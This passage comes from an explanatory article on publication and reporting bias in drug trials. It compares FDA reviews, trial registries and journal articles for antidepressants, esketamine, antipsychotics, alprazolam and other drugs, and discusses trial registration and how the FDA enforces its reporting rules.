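The article listed most of these events as "emotional lability", a term that normally means rapid mood swings. Whittington's team found no suicidal events on placebo in the article, but Spielmans and colleagues found one.

For their reanalysis, Le Noury and colleagues had the company's full report and the forms on which staff recorded what happened to individual patients. GlaxoSmithKline let them view the forms only through a website that didn't allow printing or downloading. Their total for paroxetine, which includes judgement calls, was twice the article's. They labelled one imipramine case and one placebo case as only possible. They concluded that paroxetine was "ineffective and unsafe" for adolescents, as Retraction Watch put it in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

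GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, some of which concerned promoting the drug for adolescents. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal attached a formal notice of concern to the article but did not retract it. Gizmodo's *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased teen suicides* dates the notice to 30 September 2025, 24 years after the article was published. A judge later dismissed the critic's lawsuit against the publisher.

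### Why harms are harder to compare than benefits

Trial protocols usually don't specify a primary outcome for harms, so researchers can't use one to check an article. The number of harms counted can change when a patient tells the staff about a problem, when someone writes it down, and when someone else converts the description into a standard term.

The number of suicidal events recorded also depends on how staff ask about them. Brent and colleagues cite a trial in which staff found about 2.5 times as many suicidal events by questioning patients directly and systematically as by waiting for patients to mention them. They suggest that patients with side effects may be more willing to report such events, which would make a drug look more dangerous than it is.

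A crude questionnaire can miss a real difference between drug and placebo. When GlaxoSmithKline reviewed the event reports from its paroxetine trials in young people, it found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo. The suicide questions on the depression rating scales in the same trials showed no difference.

Omitting a harm from an article matters more when the harm is rare. If a drug doubles the risk of a serious event from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A typical adult trial in the FDA's files had about 75 per group. An article that omits a harm may therefore leave out part of the only evidence of it.

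### Serious adverse events in adult trials

In *Bias in the reporting of harms in clinical trials of second-generation antidepressants* (2016), de Vries, Turner and colleagues compared FDA reviews of 133 trials for depression or anxiety, involving 31,296 patients, with the journal articles on the same trials.

The journal articles were accurate about one kind of harm, side effects that led patients to quit. De Vries, Roest and de Jonge (2019), in *Evidence-b(i)ased psychiatrie*, report that about 12% of patients on the drugs quit because of side effects, compared with 5% on placebo, and that the FDA's figures and the journals' agreed. Perhaps they agreed because quitting is easy to define and count.

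Serious adverse events were another matter. Of the 97 articles, 61 didn't mention them at all, and another 16 gave incomplete information. The team could compare only 21 articles with the FDA's reviews:

- Six agreed with the FDA and reported the events in full.
- Nine gave a different number of events.
- Six had missing or conflicting descriptions, in some cases of suicide attempts.

The discrepancies often made the drug look better relative to placebo. Some articles listed only the events that investigators thought the drug might have caused. De Vries and colleagues object that this judgement is subjective and does not justify leaving out a worrying event. Relying on it also undermines the purpose of a placebo group, which is to avoid having to guess the cause of each event.

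Hughes and colleagues used a different source, the trial summaries that companies had posted in an industry registry. For 142 trials with a matching article, the summaries listed 1,608 serious adverse events among patients on the drugs. The articles omitted 43% of these events, including 62% of the deaths and 53% of the suicides.

Those figures are not specific to antidepressants. Three of the six drugs were antipsychotics, and a fourth, atomoxetine, is mainly a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. About half of the mismatches may be innocent, because the article covered a shorter part of the trial or used a narrower rule for which events to report. In 10 of the 70 trials where the numbers disagreed, the article was more precise or listed more events. Hughes and colleagues didn't count events on placebo, so their results can't show whether the articles made the drugs look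 safer than placebo or just left out events of all kinds.

The registry, which was the fuller source, went offline in December 2011. Nearly two years later, only 19 of the 244 summaries in the study had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry. Hughes and colleagues put their copies of the summaries online.

Company summaries can also leave out events recorded in the full trial reports. Sharma and colleagues read 64,381 pages of these reports, covering 70 trials of five antidepressants. They found suicide attempts that the companies had coded as "emotional lability" or "worsening depression". "Emotional lability" was the label used in Study 329. Some harms appeared only in lists of individual patients in the appendices, which the team had for just 32 of the trials.

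Even with these documents, Sharma and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidality among adults. In children and adolescents, the odds of suicidality were 2.39 times as high on the drugs (1.31 to 4.33), according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. They stressed that the true risk of serious harm was still uncertain, because the events were rare and the trials had recorded them badly.

### When missing events change the estimated risk

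Articles can leave out serious events without changing a drug's apparent risk relative to placebo. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take placebo, and 40 in the drug group and 20 in the placebo group have a serious event. If the articles leave out half the events in each group, the published counts will be 20 and 10. The drug still appears to double the risk, but the apparent number of extra events per 1,000 patients falls from 20 to 10, and the difference is no longer statistically significant (P rises from about 0.01 to 0.07).

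This pattern seems to hold across much of medicine. In *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016) gathered 28 comparisons of published and unpublished reports, mostly on drugs. Eleven of these counted adverse events in both versions of the same studies, and the published versions typically left out 64% of the events. Adding unpublished data to 20 pooled estimates of risk made 15 more precise, but most of the 20 didn't change much in direction or significance. In *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone*, a study of two antipsychotics, the full trial reports contained 650 serious adverse events and the journal articles contained 82, but the relative risks did not differ significantly.

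There is more reason to suspect bias with antidepressants, because de Vries, Turner and colleagues found that discrepancies between FDA reviews and journal articles often favoured the drug. They had only 21 articles to compare, so they couldn't tell how large the bias was.

### Esketamine

Harms were still missing from journal articles on a newer drug, esketamine, after rules meant to fix the problem took effect. The FDA approved esketamine, a nasal spray, in 2019 for depression that hasn't responded to other treatments. By then, US law required companies to post trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov. *Reporting of harms in clinical trials of esketamine in depression* (Taillefer de Laportalière, Jullien and colleagues, 2023) compared the registry with the journal articles on ten trials, which had 2,597 participants in total.

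The registry and the articles together listed 226 serious adverse events. The articles omitted 94 (42%), including two suicide attempts and a suicide. The registry was missing 47, all from the follow-up periods of two trials. None of the ten articles explained how the investigators had decided whether esketamine caused an event.

Employees of Janssen, which makes the drug, replied in *Comments to Drs Taillefer de Laportalière, Jullien, Yrondi, Cestac, and Montastruc* (Fu, Bossie and colleagues, 2023). They argued that journal articles and registries serve different purposes. Most of the articles focused on the blinded phase of a trial, while the registry covers every phase, including weeks after patients had stopped the drug. They added that the review had ignored the systematic checks of blood pressure, sedation and suicidal thoughts that the articles reported.

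The argument about phases explains some of the gap, but 71 of the 94 missing events happened while patients were still in a treatment phase, and 39 of those came from one trial designed mainly to study long-term safety. For that trial's maintenance phase, Taillefer de Laportalière and colleagues found 13 serious adverse events in the article and 45 in the registry, for the same 603 patients. Fu and colleagues pointed out errors elsewhere in the review's table but didn't address this difference.

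Of the 94 missing events, 88 involved patients on esketamine, but 46 of the 94 came from the long-term safety trial, in which everyone took the drug. The figures are therefore good evidence that the articles understate how often serious events happened, but much weaker evidence that the omissions concealed a difference between esketamine and placebo.

Reports that doctors and patients send to regulators after approval can add evidence about rare harms, but they have no placebo group. *Safety Profile and Suicidality Associated with the Use of Esketamine*, an analysis of European reports, found a possible increase in suicide risk compared with fluoxetine and venlafaxine. Doctors give esketamine to people whom other antidepressants have failed, and these patients would probably have a higher suicide rate on any drug.

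## Follow-up studies of drugs approved from 2008 to 2013

Journal articles on whether antidepressants work have improved, although articles left out many of esketamine's harms. In 2008, Alan Goldhammer, of the drug industry's trade association, claimed that companies had become more open since 2004. His claim can be checked against two later studies, which both add the trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013: desvenlafaxine (Pristiq), vilazodone (Viibryd), levomilnacipran (Fetzima) and vortioxetine (Trintellix).

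Goldhammer was mostly right about the timing, although two failed trials from after that date still reached the journals as a success.

### How 52 negative trials dwindled to four

In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) counted how many negative trials were lost at each of several stages between the FDA's files and the reader. They started with 105 trials, 74 from the 2008 study and 31 of the newer drugs. The FDA had judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable.

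| Stage | All trials | Negative trials still visible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the FDA's files | 105 | 52 | 50% |
| Published | 77 | 25 | 32% |
| Published with a negative result | 77 | 15 | 19% |
| Published with a plainly negative conclusion | 77 | 4 | 5% |

Companies published all but one of the positive trials and fewer than half of the negative ones. Ten of the 25 published negative trials looked positive because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or replaced the primary outcome with a secondary one.

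The other 15 trials had articles that reported the failure, but 11 of these used wording that softened it. Five abstracts concluded that the drug worked. Five more had milder spin, such as saying that the drug did at least numerically better than placebo. The eleventh article had no abstract, but its discussion mentioned a "trend for efficacy". One article on fluoxetine reported P = 0.10 on the primary outcome but still concluded that the trial "demonstrates an antidepressant effect for fluoxetine" that was significantly more marked than that of placebo.

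Spin doesn't bias a meta-analysis, because the numbers in the article are correct, but it does affect people who read only the abstract. De Vries and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which readers of cancer trial abstracts rated a treatment as more beneficial when the abstract had spin. Milder spin is hard to condemn, because these drugs probably do work a little. An author who calls a non-significant advantage a trend may be closer to the truth than one who writes that the drug failed. The 27 negative trials that were never published are a much bigger problem than the 11 that were published with spin.

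De Vries and colleagues count 10 trials whose results became positive in publication, and Turner and colleagues count 13 (11 for the older drugs and 2 for the newer ones). Neither team explains the difference. The most likely reason is that some articles gave the non-significant primary result but reported a more favorable one first. Turner and colleagues judged an article by the first result it reported, while de Vries and colleagues could count the same article as negative with spin.

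The published negative trials were also harder to find because other articles cited them less often. By January 2016, the positive trials had averaged 92 citations and the negative ones 32. Negative trials with spin in the abstract averaged 36 citations and those with a clearly negative abstract 25, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.50). At those rates, the four plainly negative trials received less than 2% of all citations to these 77 trials, so a doctor who found trials by following references would hardly ever have reached one of them.

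Factors other than the trials' results may explain part of the citation gap. Nine of the negative trials ended in 2004 or later, so their articles had less time to collect citations. The positive trials also appeared in somewhat more prominent journals, with a median impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations per article) of 3.5, compared with 2.4 for the negative trials.

### What happened to the trials of the four newer drugs

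In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues repeated the 2008 comparison for 30 trials of the newer drugs, with 13,747 patients. They searched for articles that a clinician could reasonably find. They looked for mentions of missing trials in recent reviews instead of writing to the companies, as they had for the 2008 paper. One review called vilazodone's five failed trials "astonishingly unfavorable" and could cite only the FDA's files for them.

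| Drug | Positive trials | Negative trials | Negative, published as negative | Negative, published as positive | Negative, unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Vilazodone | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Levomilnacipran | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vortioxetine | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 15 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) were published transparently, meaning that the article's conclusion agreed with the FDA's, compared with 11% of the older drugs' negative trials. The odds of transparent publication were 6.6 times as high for the newer drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 26.4), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Of the 24 published trials, 17 (71%) appeared positive, compared with 50% of all 30 trials and 94% of the published trials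 of older drugs.

The 47% figure averages two very different records. The makers of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, both approved in 2013, published every negative trial. None of vilazodone's five negative trials was published, and its effect size was 0.28 in the journals but 0.16 in the FDA's files. This inflation of about 75% was larger than for any of the 12 older drugs. One company usually decides how to publish all of a drug's trials, so the 15 negative trials are evidence about four publication strategies, two of them fully open.

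Half of the trials failed, as with the older drugs, even though the median trial was three times as large (about 440 patients compared with 148). Many of the newer trials split their patients among several doses, and the drugs' average effect was smaller. If the true effect is 0.24, the average in the FDA's files, a trial with 150 patients per group succeeds only slightly more than half the time.

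The 11% for the older drugs is 4 of 37 negative trials, whereas the 2008 paper counted 3 of 36. Turner and colleagues don't explain the change, but their other figures suggest that they moved one published trial from the positive group to the negative one. They report that the odds of transparent publication were 181 times as high for positive trials of the older drugs as for negative ones, which matches their method's result for 36 of 37 positive trials and 4 of 37 negative ones. The 2008 counts would give about 239. De Vries and colleagues seem to have moved the same trial, because they count 53 positive trials in one 2018 paper and 54 in their paper on pooled articles, which used the 2008 verdicts.

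*An Update on Reporting Bias in the Antidepressant Literature*, an earlier conference version by Turner, Alavi and colleagues, gives the share of newer negative trials published transparently as 40%, which is 6 of 15 rather than 7. Reclassifying a single trial is more noticeable here because there are so few newer trials, while it hardly matters whether the older figure was 8% or 11%.

### Why the inflation disappears at approved doses

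Across the four drugs, the average effect size was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30) in the FDA's files and 0.29 (0.23 to 0.36) in the journals. The inflation of 0.05 is half that for the older drugs. As a share of the FDA average, it fell less, from about a third to about a fifth.

Those figures include every dose that the FDA could be said to have approved. Drug labels are often ambiguous, so Turner and colleagues also ran a stricter analysis with only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. In that analysis, both averages were 0.33, so there was no inflation.

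The strict analysis keeps only 12 of the 30 trials, and 11 of those are positive. For desvenlafaxine it keeps the 50 mg groups from two successful trials, and for vilazodone the 40 mg groups from the only two successful trials of that drug. It excludes all eight trials that companies hid or misreported. That leaves almost nothing the journals could have inflated, so the result does not show that the companies reported fairly.

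This happens because the FDA chooses which doses to approve based on which ones succeeded. Restricting an analysis to approved doses therefore removes failures, just as studying only approved drugs does. The strict average may still interest a doctor who prescribes 50 mg of desvenlafaxine, but it is probably too high even for them, since it comes mostly from trials selected for their good results. Some of the exclusions are also debatable. For example, De Vries and colleagues give vilazodone's approved dose as 20 to 40 mg, and two of its failed trials included a group on 20 mg.

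The broader analysis is the better test of how companies published their trials, but it doesn't establish the size of the inflation. In the conference version, the gap between the FDA's files and the journals was not statistically significant for the newer drugs alone (P = 0.25). With so few trials, that result could mean either a small bias or none.

### How two failed desvenlafaxine trials became a success

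Desvenlafaxine trials 309 and 317 were the two newer trials that the FDA did not judge positive but that were published as positive. In *A pooled analysis of two placebo-controlled trials of desvenlafaxine*, Lieberman, Montgomery and colleagues (2008) reported that after eight weeks patients had improved by 14.21 Hamilton points on the drug and 11.87 on placebo. If patients' scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points, that difference of 2.34 points is an effect size of 0.29. The FDA's figures for the same two trials give a combined effect size of 0.10, or about 0.8 points.

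Pooling the two trials could not alone have made an effect size of 0.10 statistically significant. With 220 patients on the drug and 245 on placebo, the threshold for significance was about 0.18. The result became significant because the analysis switched from carrying dropouts' last scores forward to using a mixed model.

That choice can matter a lot. Suppose a drug causes nausea, so twice as many people quit it as quit placebo, all at week 2. By then everyone in the trial has improved by 4 points.

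| | Drug (100 patients) | Placebo (100 patients) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at week 2, after improving by 4 points | 30 | 15 | |
| Finished the trial | 70 | 85 | |
| Average improvement of those who finished | 14 points | 12 points | |
| Average for all, last score carried forward | 11.0 points | 10.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Average for all, mixed model | about 14 points | about 12 points | about 2 points |

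Carrying scores forward keeps people who quit at 4 points through the end of the trial, and more people quit in the drug group. The mixed model estimates roughly what would have happened if nobody had quit. People who quit were doing as well as everyone else at week 2, and the estimate rests on the assumption that they would have gone on to improve like everyone else.

The better estimate depends on whether the question is about the effect of prescribing the drug or the effect of taking it, as with intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses. In addition, the mixed model's estimate is valid only if its assumption about the missing scores is correct.

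Both desvenlafaxine trials were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, so registration did not prevent the switch. De Vries and colleagues found 12 pooled articles on desvenlafaxine that included trials with no article of their own. They found none for vilazodone, perhaps because its failed trials used too many different doses to merge. Of the 107 such articles they found for all 16 drugs, 97 had at least one author who worked for a drug company. The researchers expect pooling and spin to matter more as it becomes harder for companies to leave a trial out altogether.

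### Whether registration caused the improvement

Trial registration means entering a trial and its planned outcomes in a public database, ideally before the trial starts. The evidence that registration caused the improvement is weaker than it first looks. Of the 30 newer trials, 22 have a registry number in Turner and colleagues' table, and all 22 reached a journal in some form. Eight have no number, and six of those went unpublished. If the unpublished trials had been a random six of the 30, the chance that all six would lack a number is about 1 in 21,000. But that calculation treats the six as independent, and five of them were trials of vilazodone, so leaving those five unpublished was closer to one decision than to five.

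The trials' end dates make the improvement look larger and its cause harder to identify. According to de Vries and colleagues, every unpublished negative trial ended before 2004, while all 25 trials that ended in 2004 or later appeared in a journal, including nine negative ones. Those 25 must all be trials of the newer drugs, because the FDA had finished reviewing the older drugs by then. The other six newer-drug trials ended earlier and are evidently the six that went unpublished.

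So some of the "newer" trials were old ones. Vilazodone reached the market in 2011, but its failures dated from before 2004. Sorting the negative trials by when they ended, instead of by when the FDA approved the drug, gives a sharper contrast:

| Negative trials | Total | Transparent publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ended before 2004 | 43 | 4 (9%) |
| Ended in 2004 or later | 9 | 7 (78%) |

(Neither team published this table, which combines de Vries and colleagues' dates with Turner and colleagues' verdicts on the articles.)

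The 47% figure therefore understates how much companies changed, and Goldhammer's date was about right. However, the 78% figure is based on only nine trials of three drugs.

Once a trial's end date is known, whether it had a registry number explains nothing more about its publication. Two desvenlafaxine trials without a number, one positive and one negative, ended in 2004 or later, and each was published in its own article. Other changes around 2004 could explain the pattern equally well, and there were many for antidepressants. The Swedish comparison had come out in 2003. In 2004, Whittington's team showed what companies had left unpublished about children, and the FDA ordered its boxed warning. Turner and colleagues also mention lawsuits and, later, a public scorecard that ranks companies by openness. They think the new rules played a major role but accept that antidepressant makers might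 have improved without them because of the scrutiny they were under.

Other specialists have tended to credit the registration rules. David Taylor, a professor of psychopharmacology in London, said in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Transparency over negative results in antidepressant trials is improving, data show* that trial registers had helped to reduce selective publishing. The best support for this view is a study, cited by Turner and colleagues, in which publication bias also fell for heart and diabetes drugs that the FDA approved after a 2007 law on registration. Those drugs had no comparable scandal, which makes a cause specific to antidepressants less likely. The study can't separate the law's effect from that of a general change in attitudes, and it covered only pivotal trials, a label that companies and regulators often attach after a trial has succeeded.

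### The journals' rule and the 2007 law

In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that from 2005 its member journals would publish only trials registered in advance. According to the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm (2022), registration must take place before the first patient enrols, and the rule may have contributed to the improvement. The registration rate rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

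The rule works because companies want to publish their positive trials in good journals, which they can do only if the trials are registered. A company doesn't yet know which trials will be positive when it registers them, so it has to register them all. The failed trials then have a public record even if nobody writes them up.

This only works if companies register trials before they begin. A company that can register late can see the result before deciding whether to register. De Vries and colleagues report that many journals don't require registration and that others accept it after the fact. Turner and colleagues point out that even some journals that officially require prior registration keep publishing trials that were registered late or never.

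In the US, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made registration compulsory for most drug trials and added a duty to post results. According to National Law Review, sponsors must submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of a trial's primary completion date, whether the results are positive or negative and whether or not the FDA ever approves the drug. In principle, this covers trials of rejected drugs, which the FDA's published reviews generally leave out. The law doesn't apply to phase 1 trials (small early studies, often in healthy volunteers) or to trials of behavioural treatments such as psychotherapy.

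The duty to post results probably had little to do with the improvement, because it took effect too late. The FDA's detailed regulations date from 2016, and according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the Bennett Institute's online tracker at the University of Oxford, the law effectively came into force only for results due after January 2018. The last article on the four newer antidepressants appeared in 2015. The duty to register is a more likely cause, but it applied to only 14 of the 25 trials that ended in 2004 or later, and companies published the other 11 too.

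A company can post a trial's results as the law requires and still describe a failed trial as a success in a journal, or not describe it there at all. But anyone can compare the posted results with the journal article, as researchers did for esketamine.

### How well companies obey the law, and what happens if they don't

In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March, it had asked more than 2,200 companies and researchers to comply voluntarily for more than 3,000 trials. Some of them may have submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality check.

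The true rate of missing results is uncertain. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the FDA didn't say what period its figure covers or how many of the trials tested drugs rather than medical devices. A widely used independent tracker puts the missing share at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. TranspariMED, which campaigns for complete reporting of trials, blames the way the law is written, because the FDA has to search a trial's files to determine whether the law applies to it.

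Neither percentage shows that companies hide failures. In its announcement, the FDA accuses them of often doing so, but its figure isn't broken down by trial outcome, and some of the sponsors are universities. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities, where researchers gain little from writing up a treatment that didn't work.

Results are also often late. Kaplan catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024, and the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit. Companies do better with studies that the FDA specifically requires as a condition of approval. According to a July 2026 article described in RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten drugs, and the vast majority of the results were public. Companies may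 finish and report these studies because the FDA is waiting for them.

McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* lists the penalties in the statute: a public notice of noncompliance, fines of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, and the loss of federal grants. Further fines can build up daily if the sponsor still doesn't comply. Because of these daily fines, the government could have collected more than $5 billion by the time of Turner and colleagues' 2022 paper.

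The FDA has hardly used these powers. It starts by sending the sponsor a private warning called a pre-notice. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026. If the sponsor does nothing, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. In July 2026, the table on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices, or about one for every 375 trials in the March mailing. None was dated 2025, and the column for fines was empty.

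Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. The agency had earlier asked Duchesnay to check whether it owed results for a trial of the pregnancy nausea drug Diclegis in pregnant adolescents.

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, formally petitioned the FDA to impose fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to make its pre-notices public.

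Campaigners disagree about whether the 2026 messages will achieve much. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, expects them to lead to the release of hundreds of missing results, because similar nudges from European regulators worked well. TranspariMED had recommended this approach to the FDA, so its view isn't neutral. Christopher Morten of New York University, who led the petition, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to start imposing fines.

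The FDA told the magazine Undark that automated emails let its existing staff reach more sponsors than case-by-case review would. This is a reasonable start, since many recipients had probably never heard from the agency about the law. But based on the record so far, a sponsor who ignores the email has little reason to expect a fine. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that Commissioner Marty Makary, who announced the campaign, has also left office.

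### Accepting articles before the results are known

Even when a trial is registered, the decision to publish is made after the results are known. De Vries and colleagues note that only about half of the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov appeared in a journal within two years of ending, and that articles often omit planned outcomes or add new ones without disclosure. They suggest that independent researchers should routinely compare registry entries with articles, because registration does not deter undisclosed changes if nobody checks the entries.

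Both teams also recommend registered reports, in which researchers send a journal the introduction and methods of a study before they run it. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and the method is sound, and the journal decides at that point whether to publish the study, whatever the result.

Accepting trials for publication before their results are known would address most of the losses that de Vries and colleagues counted. Journals would be committed to publishing negative trials, and their reviewers would know which outcome and method for handling dropouts the authors had planned to use. The desvenlafaxine authors would have had to explain why they changed theirs. Authors would have less reason to oversell a weak result, and good journals would contain more negative trials, which might narrow the gap in citations.

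Turner and colleagues favor registered reports because journals would see the protocol before anyone knew the results, as the FDA does. More than 300 journals in various fields offered this format by late 2021, but the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it.

The format is voluntary for authors as well. An academic who needs publications has a good reason to secure one in advance. A drug company gains less, because it can already get its positive trials published and would lose control over how to present the negative ones.

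## The same comparison for other drugs and for psychotherapy

Most of the evidence so far comes from trials of antidepressants for depression, which might be an unusual case. Researchers have made the same comparison for antipsychotics, for antidepressants used to treat anxiety, for a sedative, and for all the new types of drug that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002. In every comparison, some negative trials were unpublished or were published as positive. The effect on a drug's apparent benefit ranged from slight to larger than for antidepressants in depression.

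### How companies handled negative trials of other psychiatric drugs

*Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) examined the 24 short-term, placebo-controlled trials behind the approval of eight newer antipsychotics for schizophrenia. The FDA had judged 16 positive and the other eight negative or questionable. Companies published 20 of the trials and presented all 20 as successes. A reader would have counted 21 successes, because the maker of risperidone published the Canadian and American halves of one trial as if they were separate.

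The average effect size was only slightly larger in the journals (0.48) than in the FDA's files (0.44), and chance could easily explain this 8% inflation (P = 0.54). The four unpublished trials had a much smaller average effect than the published ones (0.23 compared with 0.47), but there were too few of them to lower the overall average much. With only 24 trials, the study could also have missed a moderate bias.

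In *Does publication bias make antidepressants seem more effective at treating anxiety* (2015), Roest and Williams describe how their team compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 57 trials of antidepressants for five conditions, including panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. Companies published 40 of the 41 positive trials and 9 of the 16 others. Of those nine, three were reported as positive, three were reported with the disappointing result but a conclusion that the drug worked, and three were reported accurately. The average effect was 0.33 in the FDA reviews and 0.38 in the journals, a 15% increase that was not statistically significant.

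Psychiatric News' *Reporting Bias Found in Trials of Antidepressants for Anxiety Disorders* puts the share of biased publications at almost 40%. This figure counts only the 16 negative trials, 6 of which were published with a misleading result or conclusion. Those 6 were 12% of the 49 published trials.

The comparison came out much worse for the sedative alprazolam (Xanax). Ahn-Horst and Turner (2023), in *Unpublished trials of alprazolam XR and their influence on its apparent efficacy*, looked at the extended-release version, which the FDA approved for panic disorder in 2003. In the FDA's review, only one of its five trials was positive. Two of the other four were published as positive and two never had an article of their own, so all three trials in the journals appeared positive. The effect size was 0.33 in the FDA data and 0.47 in the journals, an increase of 42%.

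One of the two converted trials had missed significance on all five of the primary outcomes that Ahn-Horst and Turner compared. Its article opened with results from the first week of treatment, although the primary analysis was at week eight, and left out patients who had quit. It then dropped 4 of the 15 treatment centres because their placebo patients had improved unusually much, which would make almost any drug look better, and reported clear benefits on every measure. The other conversion is easier to defend, because the trial succeeded on five of its seven primary outcomes and the FDA required all seven.

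The 42% figure is very uncertain. It is based on four trials, because the FDA's review gave no figures for the fifth, and on a comparison between an average of five outcomes in the FDA's files and whichever outcome each article reported first.

| Drugs and condition | FDA effect size | Negative trials | Negative trials published as negative | Inflation in journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotics, schizophrenia | 0.44 | 8 of 24 (33%) | 0 | 8% |
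| Antidepressants, anxiety disorders | 0.33 | 16 of 57 (28%) | 3 | 15% |
| Older antidepressants, depression | 0.31 | 36 of 74 (49%) | 3 | 32% |
| Alprazolam XR, panic disorder | 0.33 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 | 42% |
| Newer antidepressants, depression | 0.24 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 7 | about 20% |

(Negative trials here include questionable ones.)

In the first four rows, companies published only 6 of 64 negative trials as negative. The inflation was large for antidepressants and small for antipsychotics because companies had fewer negative antipsychotic trials to hide, not because they were more open about them.

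### Why weak drugs gain more from selective publication

Turner and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a drug with a larger effect beats placebo more often, so its maker needs fewer trials to get the two successful trials the FDA wanted. Companies ran about three trials for each antipsychotic and six for each antidepressant.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose companies report every significant trial accurately and hide all the rest:

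| True effect size | Patients per group | Trials that succeed | Average effect in published trials | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 75 | 47% | 0.45 | 45% |
| 0.44 | 75 | 76% | 0.51 | 15% |
| 0.60 | 75 | 96% | 0.62 | 3% |
| 0.31 | 300 | 97% | 0.32 | 2% |

Hiding failed trials badly distorts the evidence on a weak drug tested in small trials but barely affects the evidence on a strong one. Larger trials also reduce this distortion.

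The real comparisons fit this fairly well. Inflation was highest where most trials were negative and lowest where about a third or fewer were. Effect size alone doesn't predict inflation well, since antidepressants had almost the same effect on anxiety (0.33) as on depression (0.31) but half the inflation. Larger trials for anxiety could explain the difference. With an effect of 0.33, trials would need about 120 patients per group for 72% of them to succeed, compared with about 75 in the trials of older antidepressants for depression.

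The antipsychotics show a similar pattern. Iloperidone and ziprasidone had the smallest effects, 0.28 and 0.30, and accounted for a third of the trials but five of the eight that weren't clearly positive. Ziprasidone also had the largest inflation, 20%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a drug's unsuccessful trials lower its average effect.

Companies can still publish their unsuccessful trials when a drug's effect is weak. The newer antidepressants had the smallest average effect in the table, but their published effects were less inflated than those of the older ones because two of the four companies published all their unsuccessful trials.

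If selective publication inflates the apparent effect of weak drugs more than that of strong ones, it also makes the difference between them look smaller. The effect of antipsychotics was 42% larger than that of antidepressants in the FDA's files, but only 16% larger in the journals.

### Results against other drugs

The 8% inflation for antipsychotics applies only to comparisons with placebo. Several of the trials also compared the drug with an established antipsychotic, and the articles left out some of the unfavourable results.

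According to the FDA, iloperidone did significantly worse than the established drug in all four of its trials. Neither of the two articles on those trials reported this. Ziprasidone trial 115 had more than 400 patients, and all three doses beat placebo, but ziprasidone was significantly worse than haloperidol, a much older drug, on four of the five rating scales. The company never published the trial. The FDA's statistical reviewer noted that the secondary objective had changed after the trial ended, from comparing haloperidol with ziprasidone to comparing haloperidol with placebo.

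For a doctor choosing between antipsychotics, these omissions probably matter more than an inflation of 0.04 against placebo. They also affect whether the link between a trial's result and its publication is statistically significant. Turner and colleagues found that it was not when they counted trial 115 as positive (P = 0.09), but that it was when they counted the trial as questionable (P = 0.012).

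### Drugs outside psychiatry

*Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, by Rising, Bacchetti and Bero, covers the new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold in the US) that the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002, except for any later withdrawn from the market. The 33 applications contained 164 efficacy trials. About five years after approval, companies had published 128 of these trials (78%). The odds of publication were 4.7 times as high for trials with favourable primary outcomes (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 17.1).

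The published trials had 43 primary outcomes that did not favour the new drug. The articles omitted 20 of these and reported another four as favourable, so fewer than half were published as unfavourable. The articles also reported 15 favourable primary outcomes that weren't in the FDA's reviews.

Rising and colleagues report that 9 of 99 conclusions changed between the FDA's review and the article, all in the drug's favour. That is 9% of all the conclusions, but nine of the ten that were originally neutral or unfavourable. The other 89 already favoured the drug and had no room to improve. Rising and colleagues couldn't check whether some changes were responses to the FDA's criticism of the original analysis. They may have been, but it would be odd for a regulator's criticism to make a conclusion more favourable.

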